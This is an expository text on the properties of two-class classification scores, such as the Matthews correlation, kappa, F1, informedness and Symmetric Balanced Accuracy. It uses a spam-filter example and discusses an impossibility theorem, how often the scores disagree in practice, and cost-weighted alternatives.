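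M has maximal agreement if it reaches its highest value, c, exactly when FP = FN = 0. Recall lacks this property because flagging everything also gives a recall of 1. Loevinger's H also lacks it, because H is 1 for a filter that flags one spam message and nothing else.

Minimal agreement is the counterpart at the bottom of the scale: M reaches its lowest value exactly when TP = TN = 0, so that every answer is wrong. F1 and the Jaccard index are 0 whenever TP = 0, so a filter that flags nothing and gets 80 of 100 messages right ties with one that gets all 100 wrong. Kappa fails for another reason. An always-wrong filter has b = 1 − p and D = −p(1 − p), so

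kappa = −2p(1 − p) / [p² + (1 − p)²]

An always-wrong filter has a kappa of −1 when half the mail is spam, −0.47 at 20% and −0.02 at 1%. The backwards filter from earlier gets 20 messages right, yet its kappa of −0.290 is lower than that of an always-wrong filter in an inbox with 1% spam.

Two of the properties are symmetries:

class symmetry: M(TP, FP, FN, TN) = M(TN, FN, FP, TP)

truth–prediction symmetry: M(TP, FP, FN, TN) = M(TP, FN, FP, TN)

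A measure has class symmetry if its value stays the same when the positive and negative classes are interchanged. F1 and Jaccard lack this property. A measure has truth–prediction symmetry if its value stays the same when truth and prediction are exchanged, which gives the dual problem. Balanced accuracy lacks this property, since its value for the spam filter is 0.781 but falls to 0.714 after the exchange.

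A score M has the distance property if c − M is a distance between two labellings. This distance must be symmetric, be zero only when the labellings are identical, and obey the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C is never larger than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. For accuracy, the distance is the share of cases on which two labellings differ. The inequality holds because if A and C differ on a case, B must differ from at least one of them.

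The property is useful when the answer key contains errors. If a filter's accuracy against the key is 0.80, and the key is correct for 95% of the messages, the filter's accuracy against the truth must lie between 0.75 and 0.85.

F1 and Jaccard always rank classifiers in the same order, but 1 − Jaccard is a distance and 1 − F1 is not, because it can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose three people label 100 messages. A flags only message 1, C flags only message 2, and B flags both. F1 is 2/3 between A and B, 2/3 between B and C, and 0 between A and C. The gap between A and C is therefore 1, which is more than the sum of the other two gaps, 1/3 + 1/3. With Jaccard, the gap between A and C is also 1, but the other two gaps are 1/2 each, so the triangle inequality holds.

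Monotonicity means that correcting one mistake, with N fixed, always raises the score. Either label may change, so a false positive can become a true negative or a true positive. The definition excludes tables in which the true labels or the predictions are all in one class. F1 and Jaccard do not quite meet the strict definition given by Gösgens and colleagues, although their paper credits both measures with monotonicity. For example, a filter that flags 10 ordinary messages and no spam has an F1 of 0, which stays at 0 if it flags only 9 of them.

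Strong monotonicity drops the condition that N is fixed, so adding a correct case or removing a wrong one must raise the score. F1 and Jaccard fail because they ignore true negatives. Kappa fails only for classifiers that do worse than chance. Above chance, an extra error raises kappa's denominator and cannot raise its numerator, so kappa falls. Below chance, kappa is negative, and the larger denominator can bring it closer to zero. If the backwards filter gives 100 more false alarms, its kappa rises from −0.290 to −0.154, while its Matthews correlation falls from −0.491 to −0.560.

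A score has a constant baseline if a blind guesser's average is the same for all margins and all N. Accuracy does not have one, since a guesser who flags 30 of the 100 messages averages 0.62 and one who flags a single message averages 0.794. The definition excludes guessers who give every case the same label. Without this exclusion, a constant baseline would conflict with maximal agreement, because a guesser who flags nothing in an inbox without spam matches the true labels perfectly.

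An approximate constant baseline requires only that the guesser's expected table always gets the same score. This is equivalent to the exact version for scores that are linear in TP when the margins are fixed.

| Property | F1 | Jaccard | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal agreement | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Minimal agreement | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
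| Class symmetry | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Truth–prediction symmetry | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Distance | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Monotonicity | almost | almost | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Strong monotonicity | no | no | yes | almost | no | yes |
| Constant baseline | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Approximate constant baseline | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

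"Almost" marks scores that pass except for ties in extreme tables. Balanced accuracy has one such tie under strong monotonicity, because a filter that catches all the spam has a recall of 1, which stays at 1 if the filter catches one more spam message. Informedness and markedness have the same entries as balanced accuracy, because informedness is twice balanced accuracy minus 1, markedness is informedness with truth and prediction exchanged, and neither change affects any of the properties.

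### The impossibility theorem

No score in the table has both the distance property and a constant baseline. Gösgens and colleagues prove that no two-class score can have both and also be monotone. The proof uses labellings like those of A, B and C above. Suppose that there are N messages, with N at least 3, and consider three scores:

- x is the score between two labellings that each flag one message, but not the same one: M(0, 1, 1, N − 2).
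- y is the score between a labelling that flags one message and a labelling that flags that message and one other: M(1, 1, 0, N − 2).
- z is the score between a labelling that flags one message and a labelling that flags two different ones: M(0, 2, 1, N − 3).

The gap between A and C is c − x, and the gaps between A and B and between B and C are both c − y. The triangle inequality says that c − x ≤ 2(c − y), which rearranges to

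2y − c ≤ x

Now suppose that exactly one message is spam. A guesser who flags one message at random hits it with probability 1/N and scores c, and otherwise scores x. A guesser who flags two hits it with probability 2/N and scores y, and otherwise scores z. A constant baseline makes the two averages equal. Multiplying both by N gives c + (N − 1)x = 2y + (N − 2)z, or

2y − c = (N − 1)x − (N − 2)z

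Together, the two results give (N − 1)x − (N − 2)z ≤ x, which simplifies to x ≤ z. But correcting one false alarm turns the table for z into the table for x, so monotonicity requires x > z. Therefore, no measure can have all three properties.

With 100 messages, accuracy, Jaccard and the Matthews correlation each break a different one of the three requirements:

| | x | y | z | Gap from A to C | Gap through B | Average, one random flag | Average, two random flags |
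|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| Jaccard | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Matthews correlation | −0.010 | 0.704 | −0.014 | 1.010 | 0.593 | 0 | 0 |

The baseline of accuracy drops when the guesser flags a second message. The Matthews correlation has a constant baseline but violates the triangle inequality by a wide margin. Jaccard passes both tests here, although its baseline varies in general, and it avoids the contradiction only because x = z. The proof therefore depends on strict monotonicity, meaning that correcting a mistake must raise the score.

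### Without the distance property

Gösgens and colleagues consider a score without monotonicity highly undesirable, so they consider dropping one of the other two properties instead. If they drop distance, then under some smoothness conditions, any score with all the remaining properties must be D divided by a normaliser.

The properties also restrict the normaliser. A perfect filter has b = p and D = p(1 − p), and an always-wrong one has b = 1 − p and D = −p(1 − p). For these to score 1 and −1, the normaliser must equal p(1 − p) in both cases. Kappa's normaliser does so when b = p, but when b = 1 − p it is [p² + (1 − p)²]/2, which is larger unless p is one half. The normaliser of informedness equals p(1 − p) in both cases but changes when p and b are swapped.

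A simple way to meet all the conditions is to average the normalisers of informedness and markedness. Gösgens and colleagues use a power mean and call the resulting family Generalized Means:

GM(r) = D / [½(p(1 − p))ʳ + ½(b(1 − b))ʳ]^(1/r)

For the spam filter, the two quantities to be averaged are 0.16 and 0.21.

| r | Type of mean | Normaliser | Filter's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | harmonic | 0.1816 | 0.496 |
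| towards 0 | geometric | 0.1833 | 0.491 |
| 1 | arithmetic | 0.1850 | 0.486 |

As r falls without limit, the score approaches 0.5625, the filter's informedness, and as r rises without limit it approaches 0.429, its markedness.

The geometric case, the limit as r tends to 0, is the Matthews correlation. Let X be b(1 − b) divided by p(1 − p), so that the normaliser is p(1 − p) times [½(1 + Xʳ)]^(1/r). As r tends to 0, the logarithm of the second factor, ln[½(1 + Xʳ)]/r, tends to ½ ln X. The factor therefore tends to √X, and the normaliser to √[p(1 − p)b(1 − b)].

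For r = −1, dividing by a harmonic mean is the same as multiplying by the average of the reciprocals:

GM(−1) = ½ × D/[p(1 − p)] + ½ × D/[b(1 − b)] = ½(informedness + markedness)

Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this is the average of recall, specificity, precision and negative predictive value. For the filter it is (0.75 + 0.8125 + 0.50 + 0.929)/4 = 0.748. Gösgens and colleagues call it Symmetric Balanced Accuracy and found no earlier use of it for classifiers, though it was already known in clustering as a measure by Sokal and Sneath.

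The arithmetic mean of the four rates has a baseline of 0.5 for any margins, because a blind guesser's rates average b, 1 − b, p and 1 − p, which add up to 2. P4, the harmonic mean of the same rates, has no fixed baseline. Its value is 0.363 for the expected table with 30 blind flags, and it changes with the margins.

For two classes, Gösgens and colleagues call the Matthews correlation a natural choice. For more than two, Symmetric Balanced Accuracy is better in that it keeps all its properties, while the usual multiclass formula for the Matthews correlation loses even monotonicity. Suppose one case belongs to class 1, seven to class 2 and one to class 3. A classifier labels six of the seven class 2 cases as class 1 and gets the other three cases right. Its Matthews correlation is 0.400. If it also mislabels the seventh as class 1, the score rises to 0.411.

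### Without the exact baseline

The other option is to keep the distance property and accept an approximate baseline. Correlation Distance does this by turning the Matthews correlation into an angle:

Correlation Distance = arccos(Matthews correlation)/π

The Matthews correlation is the cosine of the angle between two arrows in a space with 100 dimensions. The first arrow's coordinates are the true classes of the 100 messages, written as 1 for spam and 0 for ordinary mail, with their average subtracted. The second is built the same way from the filter's labels. Angles obey the triangle inequality, so the angle divided by 180 degrees can serve as a distance. The spam filter's angle is 60.6 degrees, which puts it 0.337 from the truth. A perfect filter is at 0, an always-wrong one at 1, and the guesser's expected table at 0.5.

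The direct gap between A and C is 0.5032, and the gaps from A to B and from B to C add up to the same number. In return, the baseline moves slightly, because one random flag is on average 0.4982 from the truth and two random flags are on average 0.4995 from it.

The Matthews correlation averages exactly zero over all shufflings of the labels, but Correlation Distance need not average exactly 0.5, because the arccosine is not linear. The error is small because the arccosine curve is symmetric about a correlation of zero, so much of the error on one side cancels the error on the other. Another distance, √[2(1 − Matthews correlation)], lacks this symmetry. In the earlier example of five messages, two of them spam, with one random flag, the correlation is 0.612 for two of the flag's five possible positions and −0.408 for the other three. Correlation Distance averages 0.496 instead of 0.5, an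 error of less than 1%. The other distance averages 1.359 instead of 1.414, an error of about 4%.

Correlation Distance always ranks classifiers in the same order as the Matthews correlation, so choosing between the two never changes which classifier wins on a single test set. The theorem only rules out a single measure that can be averaged over guesses without error and also used to bound the effect of incorrect reference labels. Gösgens and colleagues leave open whether a continuous transformation can also turn Symmetric Balanced Accuracy into a distance.

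### Empty rows and columns

The list also helps assign a score when a formula gives 0/0. If a filter flags nothing in an inbox that has some spam, its Matthews correlation is undefined, and Gösgens and colleagues set it to 0, the baseline. If the inbox has no spam either, the labels match perfectly, so maximal agreement requires a score of 1. For balanced accuracy, they replace an undefined recall with its chance level, b.

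That last rule gives odd results. Suppose an inbox has no spam and the filter flags 5 of 100 messages. The rule sets recall to 0.05, and specificity is 0.95, so balanced accuracy is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 with 95 false alarms. Taken literally, the rule gives 0.5 to a filter that flags nothing, although the maximal agreement property requires a score of 1.

Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure*, describe a different solution by Fabrizio Sebastiani. His measure K equals informedness when both classes occur, and twice the specificity minus 1 when there are no positive cases. The filter with 5 false alarms gets a K of 0.90, against an informedness of 0 under the other rule. K distinguishes 5 false alarms from 95, which is useful for someone who runs spam-free inboxes, but a blind guesser who flags 5% also gets 0.90. Neither value can show whether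 a filter recognises spam, because the test set contains none. Hand and colleagues leave undefined cases aside as a practical matter, though they warn that software may return misleading values without the user noticing.

### How often the scores disagree

Gösgens and colleagues also measured how often the choice of score matters. Their largest two-class test used the rain forecasts of Yandex.Weather, a Russian weather service. A model predicted rain at horizons from ten minutes to two hours, and six thresholds for turning its probabilities into "rain" or "no rain" gave six classifiers. Over 12 days, they counted how often two scores disagreed about which of two classifiers was better, in percent:

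| | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Kappa | Matthews correlation | Symmetric Balanced Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.5 | 41.0 | 37.5 | 44.3 | 55.9 |
| Balanced accuracy | | 55.6 | 58.9 | 52.0 | 40.4 |
| F1 | | | 3.3 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Kappa | | | | 6.7 | 18.3 |
| Matthews correlation | | | | | 11.4 |

The 96.5% is partly a result of the set-up. The six classifiers differ only in their threshold, and rain is rare, at about 5% of cases. At the two-hour horizon, going from the lowest threshold to the highest cut the share of rain caught from 72% to 36%, and cut false alarms from 4.25% of all forecasts to 0.68%. Accuracy therefore favours high thresholds, while balanced accuracy favours low ones because it gives rain as much weight as dry weather. The measures would probably disagree less about unrelated algorithms.

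Gösgens and colleagues suggest that scores with more of the listed properties agree better with one another. They found some support by searching all examples with up to ten cases, where the Matthews correlation and two other Generalized Means were the hardest to tell apart. But these three scores share a numerator and differ only in how they average the same two quantities, so their close agreement is unsurprising. The rain data fit the claim poorly. The Matthews correlation disagreed with Symmetric Balanced Accuracy, which has the same properties, in 11.4% of comparisons, but disagreed with F1, which lacks most of them, in only 3.4%.

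Measures tend to disagree less about how to rank models when the classes in a test set are balanced. On ImageNet, a standard image collection with classes of equal size, the top four of ten leading models kept their order under every score. The fifth and sixth, with accuracies of 86.46% and 86.43%, changed places under Symmetric Balanced Accuracy. On a set of film reviews with five classes of unequal size, FastText ranked fifth of seven systems on accuracy, second on kappa and fourth on the Matthews correlation.

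Opitz found a similar pattern in a 2017 competition to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The organisers ranked 37 systems by balanced accuracy, and two shared first place with 68.1%. The fifth-placed system had higher accuracy than either winner, and its recalls for the three classes were all between 64.0% and 69.8%, while one winner's recalls ranged from 51.4% to 87.8%.

These rates show that the choice of score matters, but not which score is right. Hand and colleagues see little value in such experiments because different scores measure different things. The clustering paper by Gösgens and colleagues includes one test against an outside standard. A news aggregator had two algorithms for grouping articles into events, and the researchers scored both against a grouping made by hand. The second algorithm scored higher on the clustering versions of kappa, Jaccard, the Matthews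 correlation and Symmetric Balanced Accuracy. The first scored higher on the clustering version of accuracy, by 0.9915 to 0.9901. An online experiment then found that the second served users better. This is evidence against accuracy when nearly all pairs of articles are true negatives, but it covers only two algorithms, and Jaccard also ranked them correctly despite having no constant baseline and no class symmetry.

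### Which properties have an argument behind them

The properties on the list are not equally well supported. The constant baseline has the strongest support. Without it, a classifier can score higher by changing how many cases it labels positive, as a blind guesser can with F1, and a middling score is hard to interpret. Maximal and minimal agreement make the ends of the scale easier to read, but a low score for an always-wrong classifier matters little in practice, because such classifiers are rare and reversing their answers would fix them. Kappa fails minimal agreement and strong monotonicity only for classifiers worse than chance.

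Gösgens and colleagues argue for truth–prediction symmetry on the grounds that "similarity is usually understood as a symmetric concept", though they accept that some applications may call for an asymmetric measure. Their argument suits comparisons between two raters or two clusterings. It is weaker for a spam filter with a trusted answer key, for the reasons that led Ebert and Milne to accept informedness and reject markedness. This matters because truth–prediction symmetry is the only substantial reason on the list to prefer the Matthews correlation to informedness. Neither measure has the distance property, but informedness lacks it automatically because a distance must be symmetric.

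The paper assumes class symmetry in its list of properties without arguing for it, and notes that two-class tasks may treat the positive class differently. Class symmetry is reasonable when the class names are arbitrary.

They want the distance property only "in some applications", so the theorem shows a conflict between two properties that most users want and one that few need.

### Other lists

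Opitz starts from what researchers seem to expect when they choose a "macro" score, one that treats the classes evenly, and lists five properties:

- Monotonicity: an extra correct answer never lowers the score, and an extra wrong one never raises it. Ties are allowed.
- Class sensitivity: at least in some tables, the effect of an answer depends on its class. Accuracy lacks this, and the local exchange of classes that Brogueira and Figueiredo define is its opposite.
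- Class decomposability: the score is an unweighted mean of one score per class.
- Prevalence invariance: multiplying all the cases of one true class by a constant changes nothing.
- Chance correction: the number of classes alone sets an upper limit on what a blind guesser can expect. It is strict if every guesser gets exactly that limit, and complete if the value is also the same for any number of classes.

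Macro recall (balanced accuracy) has all five properties. Macro precision and macro F1 lack only prevalence invariance. Kappa and the Matthews correlation have only class sensitivity and complete chance correction, and accuracy has only monotonicity. Opitz's finding that the Matthews correlation is not monotone applies only to the multiclass formula, as in the nine-case example. Kappa is not monotone even with two classes, as the backwards filter's extra false alarms show.

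The term "chance-corrected" can also cover different requirements. Opitz counts macro F1 as chance-corrected because a guesser's expected score cannot exceed 0.5 with two classes. But it fails the constant-baseline test of Gösgens and colleagues, because a guesser in the spam example averages 0.50 when flagging 20% of the messages but only 0.25 when flagging 90%.

The most important difference is that Opitz lists prevalence invariance and Gösgens and colleagues do not. Gösgens and colleagues list truth–prediction symmetry, which Opitz omits. If the filter moves from an inbox with 20% spam to one with 1%, its Symmetric Balanced Accuracy falls from 0.748 to 0.650, while its balanced accuracy stays at 0.781.

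Requiring both properties would create a second conflict. Suppose a score doesn't change when we multiply a column of the table (a true class) by a constant. If the score is also symmetric between truth and prediction, it doesn't change when we multiply a row either. The filter's rows are 15, 15 and 5, 65. Dividing the first column by 5 and the second by 65, then multiplying the top row by 65/15, gives rows of 13, 1 and 1, 1. The same steps reduce any table without zeros to its odds ratio and three 1s, so the score can depend only on the odds ratio. But the odds ratio grows without limit as false alarms approach zero, even if the filter still misses a quarter of the spam. If the score is continuous, a filter with no false alarms that misses a quarter of the spam must therefore get the same top score as a perfect one, which violates maximal agreement.

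Yule's Q, equal to (odds ratio − 1)/(odds ratio + 1), is a score of this kind. It is 0.857 for the filter and 1 for the cautious filter that catches 36% of the spam without a false alarm. Warrens considers three requirements for a coefficient: it should be 0 when truth and prediction are independent, and it should be able to reach both a maximum of 1 and a minimum of −1 at any margins. Of the coefficients he examines, only a few meet all three, including Yule's Q, while kappa and the Matthews correlation do not. The requirement for the maximum contradicts maximal agreement, because a filter with 30 flags and 20 spam messages cannot be perfect and yet must be able to score 1. As with Loevinger's H, Warrens thinks it suits test questions but not raters.

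Hand and colleagues object to a universal list of properties. They separate structural properties, such as monotonicity, a bounded range and a constant baseline, from those that should depend on the problem. The latter include whether some errors are worse than others, whether all four counts matter, whether the classes should be treated equally and whether the score has a direct meaning, such as a probability.

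| Requirement | Gösgens and colleagues | Opitz | Hand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming the classes changes nothing | wanted | not listed | depends on the problem |
| Truth and prediction can change places | wanted, with exceptions | not listed | not listed |
| Better answers never lower the score | wanted, strictly | wanted, ties allowed | structural |
| Guessers cannot gain by changing how often they say "positive" | wanted | wanted as an upper limit | structural |
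| Class proportions do not matter | not listed | wanted for "macro" scores | no bias towards the larger class, if the problem calls for it |
| Errors can have different costs | not listed | not listed | depends on the problem |

Their criticism is strongest against class symmetry. They contrast fraud detection, where one class has a special status, with a speech recogniser that distinguishes a spoken "yes" from "no", where neither does. Their criticism is weaker against the structural properties, which they list without discussing further. A bank that cares more about missed fraud than about false alarms still needs a score that a detector can't raise by flagging transactions at random.

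## When should the two classes be treated differently?

A bank looking for fraud cares more about one class than the other, and so does a doctor looking for cancer. For them, a score that stays the same when the classes are interchanged may be the wrong choice.

### Searching for documents

A search engine may leave out millions of irrelevant documents, and nobody counts them. Powers lists this neglect of negative examples among the biases of recall, precision and the F-measure. Hand and colleagues reply that this is a property, not a shortcoming, because whether the negatives matter depends on the user's aims. A search score that rewards true positives but ignores true negatives cannot be invariant when the two classes are interchanged.

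This defence of F1 hardly applies outside search. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, find F1 inappropriate for general classification problems. F1 is also criticised as hard to interpret, because it isn't the probability of any event. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-Measure*, instead offer the Jaccard index, which is the probability that a message is both spam and flagged, given that it is at least one of the two.

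Powers tolerates F1 when only one class matters, but he denies that it is ever the best measure, saying "There is always something better". He adds that the error from using it is sometimes small. In search, for example, if the filter's 15 hits, 15 false alarms and 5 misses stay fixed while the number of true negatives grows without limit, both p and b shrink towards zero. Kappa, 2D/(p + b − 2pb), then approaches 2tp/(p + b), which is F1, and the Matthews correlation approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall, 0.61. So in a very large collection, correcting F1 for chance changes almost nothing.

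Informedness, which Powers recommends when there is a trusted answer key, does badly in document search because it tends to be close to recall when nearly all documents are irrelevant. Suppose a collection has 20 relevant documents and a million irrelevant ones. One engine returns 30 documents, 15 of them relevant, and another returns 10,016, of which 16 are relevant. Informedness is 0.75 for the first and 0.79 for the second, while F1 is 0.60 and 0.003. Few people would read ten thousand more results to find one more relevant document. Powers recommends informedness only when nothing further is known about the costs of errors.

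### Two filters and three invariant scores

The harm done by each type of error also matters when all four counts are known. We can compare the original spam filter, A, with a filter B that flags only 12 of the same 100 messages, 10 of them spam.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| TP, FP, FN, TN | 15, 15, 5, 65 | 10, 2, 10, 78 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | 0.8125 | 0.975 |
| Informedness | 0.5625 | 0.475 |
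| Kappa | 0.474 | 0.559 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.491 | 0.585 |
| F1, spam positive | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| F1, ordinary mail positive | 0.867 | 0.929 |

Informedness is higher for filter A, while kappa and the Matthews correlation are higher for filter B. All three are invariant under class exchange, so we can't use invariance to decide which filter is better.

A common compromise is to report agreement separately for each class. The user guide of GATE, a toolkit for processing text, recommends giving the positive and negative specific agreement beside kappa. These are the F1 scores in the last two rows, and both are higher for B even though B misses half the spam. That may be fine for email, but if the positive cases were tumours, a doctor would want to know how many were missed. Recall and specificity show this difference directly, so they are better to report when one set of labels is the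 truth.

### The cost of a missed case

Informedness is 1 minus the share of spam missed and minus the share of ordinary mail flagged. With 20 spam messages and 80 ordinary ones, that is

informedness = 1 − FN/20 − FP/80 = 1 − (4 × FN + FP)/80

When 20% of messages are spam, ranking filters by informedness is the same as ranking them by total cost, with a missed spam message costing four times as much as a false alarm. At prevalence p, the ratio is (1 − p)/p. Suppose that, on the same messages, filter A misses 5 spam messages and raises 15 false alarms, while filter B misses 10 and raises 2. With a ratio of 4, A costs 4 × 5 + 15 = 35 and B costs 4 × 10 + 2 = 42, so A is better. If both errors cost the same, A costs 20 and B costs 12, so B is better.

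| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Filter A | Filter B | Flag nothing | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 20 | 80 |
| 2.6 | 28 | 28 | 52 | 80 |
| 4 | 35 | 42 | 80 | 80 |
| 20 | 115 | 202 | 400 | 80 |

Of the four options, filter B is best when a miss is 0.2 to 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, and filter A is best when it is 2.6 to 13 times as bad. Above 13, it is best to flag everything. Most people would probably rather see some spam than lose real mail, which favours B. If the same table came from a test for a dangerous but treatable disease, A would be the more likely choice.

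Youden wrote in 1950 that his index, also called informedness, "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this holds for the two error rates but not for individual patients. In Smits's example, a test has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups of 120 people. Informedness gives one missed patient the same weight as three false alarms in the group where 25% are ill, and one false alarm the same weight as three missed patients in the group where 75% are ill. It therefore selects the same cut-off in both groups, whereas Cohen's kappa, which Smits uses to represent equal weight for each error, selects different ones.

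So informedness stays fixed when the class proportions change, but the relative weight it gives to misses and false alarms does not. Smits finds it hard to imagine that an oncologist would judge a missed lung cancer differently in men and women because the disease is more common in men. He accepts the shifting weights in some health systems. When a disease is rare, a positive screening result may only send someone to a doctor, so false alarms do little harm. When it is common, a positive result may lead straight to an invasive procedure. He objects only to using informedness by default.

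Other scores also imply relative weights for false alarms and missed spam, though these weights vary from one classifier to another. The next table gives the number of extra false alarms that would cancel out one extra caught spam message when each filter's results change slightly.

| Score | Near filter A | Near filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Kappa | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| F1, spam positive | 2.3 | 2.2 |
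| Matthews correlation | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Informedness | 4 | 4 |

Informedness is the only score above 2.6 and the only one in this table that is higher for A. Warrens remarks that many users of kappa don't realise it gives equal weight to the two errors. However, one miss does not cancel one false alarm, because kappa compares the filter with a guesser who flags as often as the filter does. When spam is rare, every extra flag adds to the guesser's expected errors, which makes the filter look better by comparison.

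Weighted kappa lets the user set the weight r on misses, but Smits notes that it doesn't always select the same cut-off as the expected cost does. The two filters show how the measures can disagree. With r = 0.7, the weighted cost is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 = 8.0 for A and 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 for B, so B has the lower cost. Weighted kappa, however, is 0.53 for A and 0.50 for B, because it compares each filter with random guessing at the same flagging rate, and guessing at A's higher rate has a higher weighted cost. Someone who knows the costs should therefore compare the filters by their weighted cost.

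*From blue November to broader diagnosis*, a paper on Youden's index, says that deciding which error is more serious is a clinical matter, not a statistical one. It also recalls Youden's reasons for caution about both errors: a patient whose case is missed may lose the chance of timely treatment, and a false alarm may use up resources that ill patients need.

Errors have costs even when nobody discusses them. *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* recommends at least checking whether the sensitivity and specificity proposed for a test, together with the prevalence, imply a plainly absurd cost ratio. For the search engines above, informedness fails any such check because it implies that one missed document is as costly as 50,000 irrelevant results. Knowing only which error is worse, which Smits thinks is enough, wouldn't settle the choice between A and B, since a miss could be worse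 than a false alarm but still cost less than 2.6 of them. Still, deciding whether the ratio is above or below 2.6 is easier than estimating it exactly.

### Exchanging the costs together with the classes

If the two kinds of error have different costs, a cost-weighted score changes when the classes are interchanged but the costs are not. With spam as the positive class, a cost of 4 for each false negative and 1 for each false positive gives totals of 35 for A and 42 for B. With ordinary mail as the positive class, A has 15 false negatives and 5 false positives, and B has 2 and 10. The same costs then give 4 × 15 + 5 = 65 for A and 4 × 2 + 10 = 18 for B, so the ranking reverses.

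That calculation is a mistake, because the 4 belonged to missed spam, which is now a false positive. Moving the cost along with the class gives 15 + 4 × 5 = 35 for A and 2 + 4 × 10 = 42 for B, as before. In symbols, the cost

C(FN, FP; cost of FN, cost of FP)

stays the same if both pairs change places. Weighted kappa behaves in the same way when r becomes 1 − r.

When one kind of error does more harm than the other, this requirement is more reasonable than plain invariance because it keeps the result independent of the class names but still lets the consequences of errors matter. It is also a weak requirement, since F1 meets it if the user specifies "F1 for spam" and always calculates it for spam, whichever class the software calls positive.

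Plain invariance, by contrast, restricts which costs a score can express. Suppose that a score ranks classifiers by c × FN + FP, where the cost ratio c may depend on the prevalence p. After class exchange, it ranks them by c(1 − p) × FP + FN. The two rankings always agree only if

c(1 − p) = 1/c(p)

Accuracy (c = 1) and informedness (c = (1 − p)/p) satisfy this condition, but a fixed ratio of 4 does not. At p = ½ the condition becomes c = 1/c, so c must be 1, and an invariant score of this kind has to treat the two errors as equally serious on a balanced test set. A clinic where half the patients are ill and a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm therefore can't use such a score to rank its tests correctly.

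### Starting from the problem

Hand and colleagues' 2024 review centers on the argument that researchers should first state their aim, use it to decide which of the problem-dependent properties they need, and explain how the chosen measure fits. Researchers often follow custom instead. The review cites a meta-analysis in which about 97% of published results were error rates, which count false positives and false negatives equally, and argues that the two mistakes are not equally serious in most problems.

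Correct answers can have costs too. For card fraud, they describe a measure that charges for every investigation, including those that uncover a real fraud:

cost = (k × FN + FP + TP) × cost of one investigation

Here k is the cost of a missed fraud divided by the cost of an investigation. If the 20 spam messages were frauds, A would cost as much as 5k + 30 investigations and B as much as 10k + 12. The two costs would be equal at k = 3.6 instead of 2.6, because they now include investigating the frauds that are caught.

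Their checklist marks accuracy and kappa as symmetric but leaves out balanced accuracy, informedness, markedness and the Matthews correlation, which are also symmetric.

A group at the University of Liège has turned the idea of matching a measure to the problem into a formula. Piérard, Halin and colleagues (2024), in *The Tile*, assign an importance, I, to each of the four outcomes and define a ranking score as the share of the total importance that falls on correct answers:

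ranking score = (I_TP × TP + I_TN × TN) / (I_TP × TP + I_TN × TN + I_FN × FN + I_FP × FP)

This has the same form as the fraction that Warrens corrected for chance. Many familiar scores are special cases. When the prevalence is fixed, some others, including kappa, rank classifiers in the same order as one of these special cases. At 20% spam, the importance values are as follows, with kappa rescaled to 0.68 × kappa + 0.32.

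| Score | Caught spam | Passed ordinary mail | Missed spam | False alarm | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.833 |
| F1, spam positive | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.781 | 0.738 |
| Kappa, rescaled | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.642 | 0.700 |

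Piérard and colleagues prove that swapping the classes has the same effect as swapping the importance values, I_TP with I_TN and I_FN with I_FP. If these values are fixed, the ranking of classifiers therefore stays the same after a class swap only if I_TP = I_TN and I_FN = I_FP, and every score that meets this condition ranks classifiers as accuracy does. Balanced accuracy and kappa are invariant because their importance values depend on p in a way that swaps them when p becomes 1 − p.

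The Matthews correlation does not belong to this family because it breaks one of the group's axioms, that blindly mixing classifiers must not reliably produce something better than the best of them or worse than the worst. Suppose one filter catches 4 of the 20 spam messages without a false alarm, and another catches all 20 with 40 false alarms. Both have a Matthews correlation of 0.408. Choosing between them by coin toss for each message gives, on average, 12 hits and 20 false alarms, and a table with those counts has a correlation of only 0.300. Kappa is 0.286 for both filters and for the mixture. If each error has a fixed price, the mixture costs the average of what the two filters cost, so the Matthews correlation can't represent any such prices. Piérard and colleagues report that P4, Scott's pi and the average of recall, specificity, precision and negative predictive value also break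 their axioms. This is a good reason not to rank classifiers by these scores when errors have known costs, but it has little bearing on agreement between two raters.

Sometimes nobody knows how much each kind of error matters, for example when the organiser of a competition can't foresee every use of the entries. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification*, propose a way to compromise between two scores, such as recall and specificity, or F1 for one class and F1 for the other. They measure the distance between two rankings by the share of pairs of classifiers that the rankings put in opposite orders. They connect the two scores by a continuous path of ranking scores, along which the distances add up exactly, and choose the score at the midpoint.

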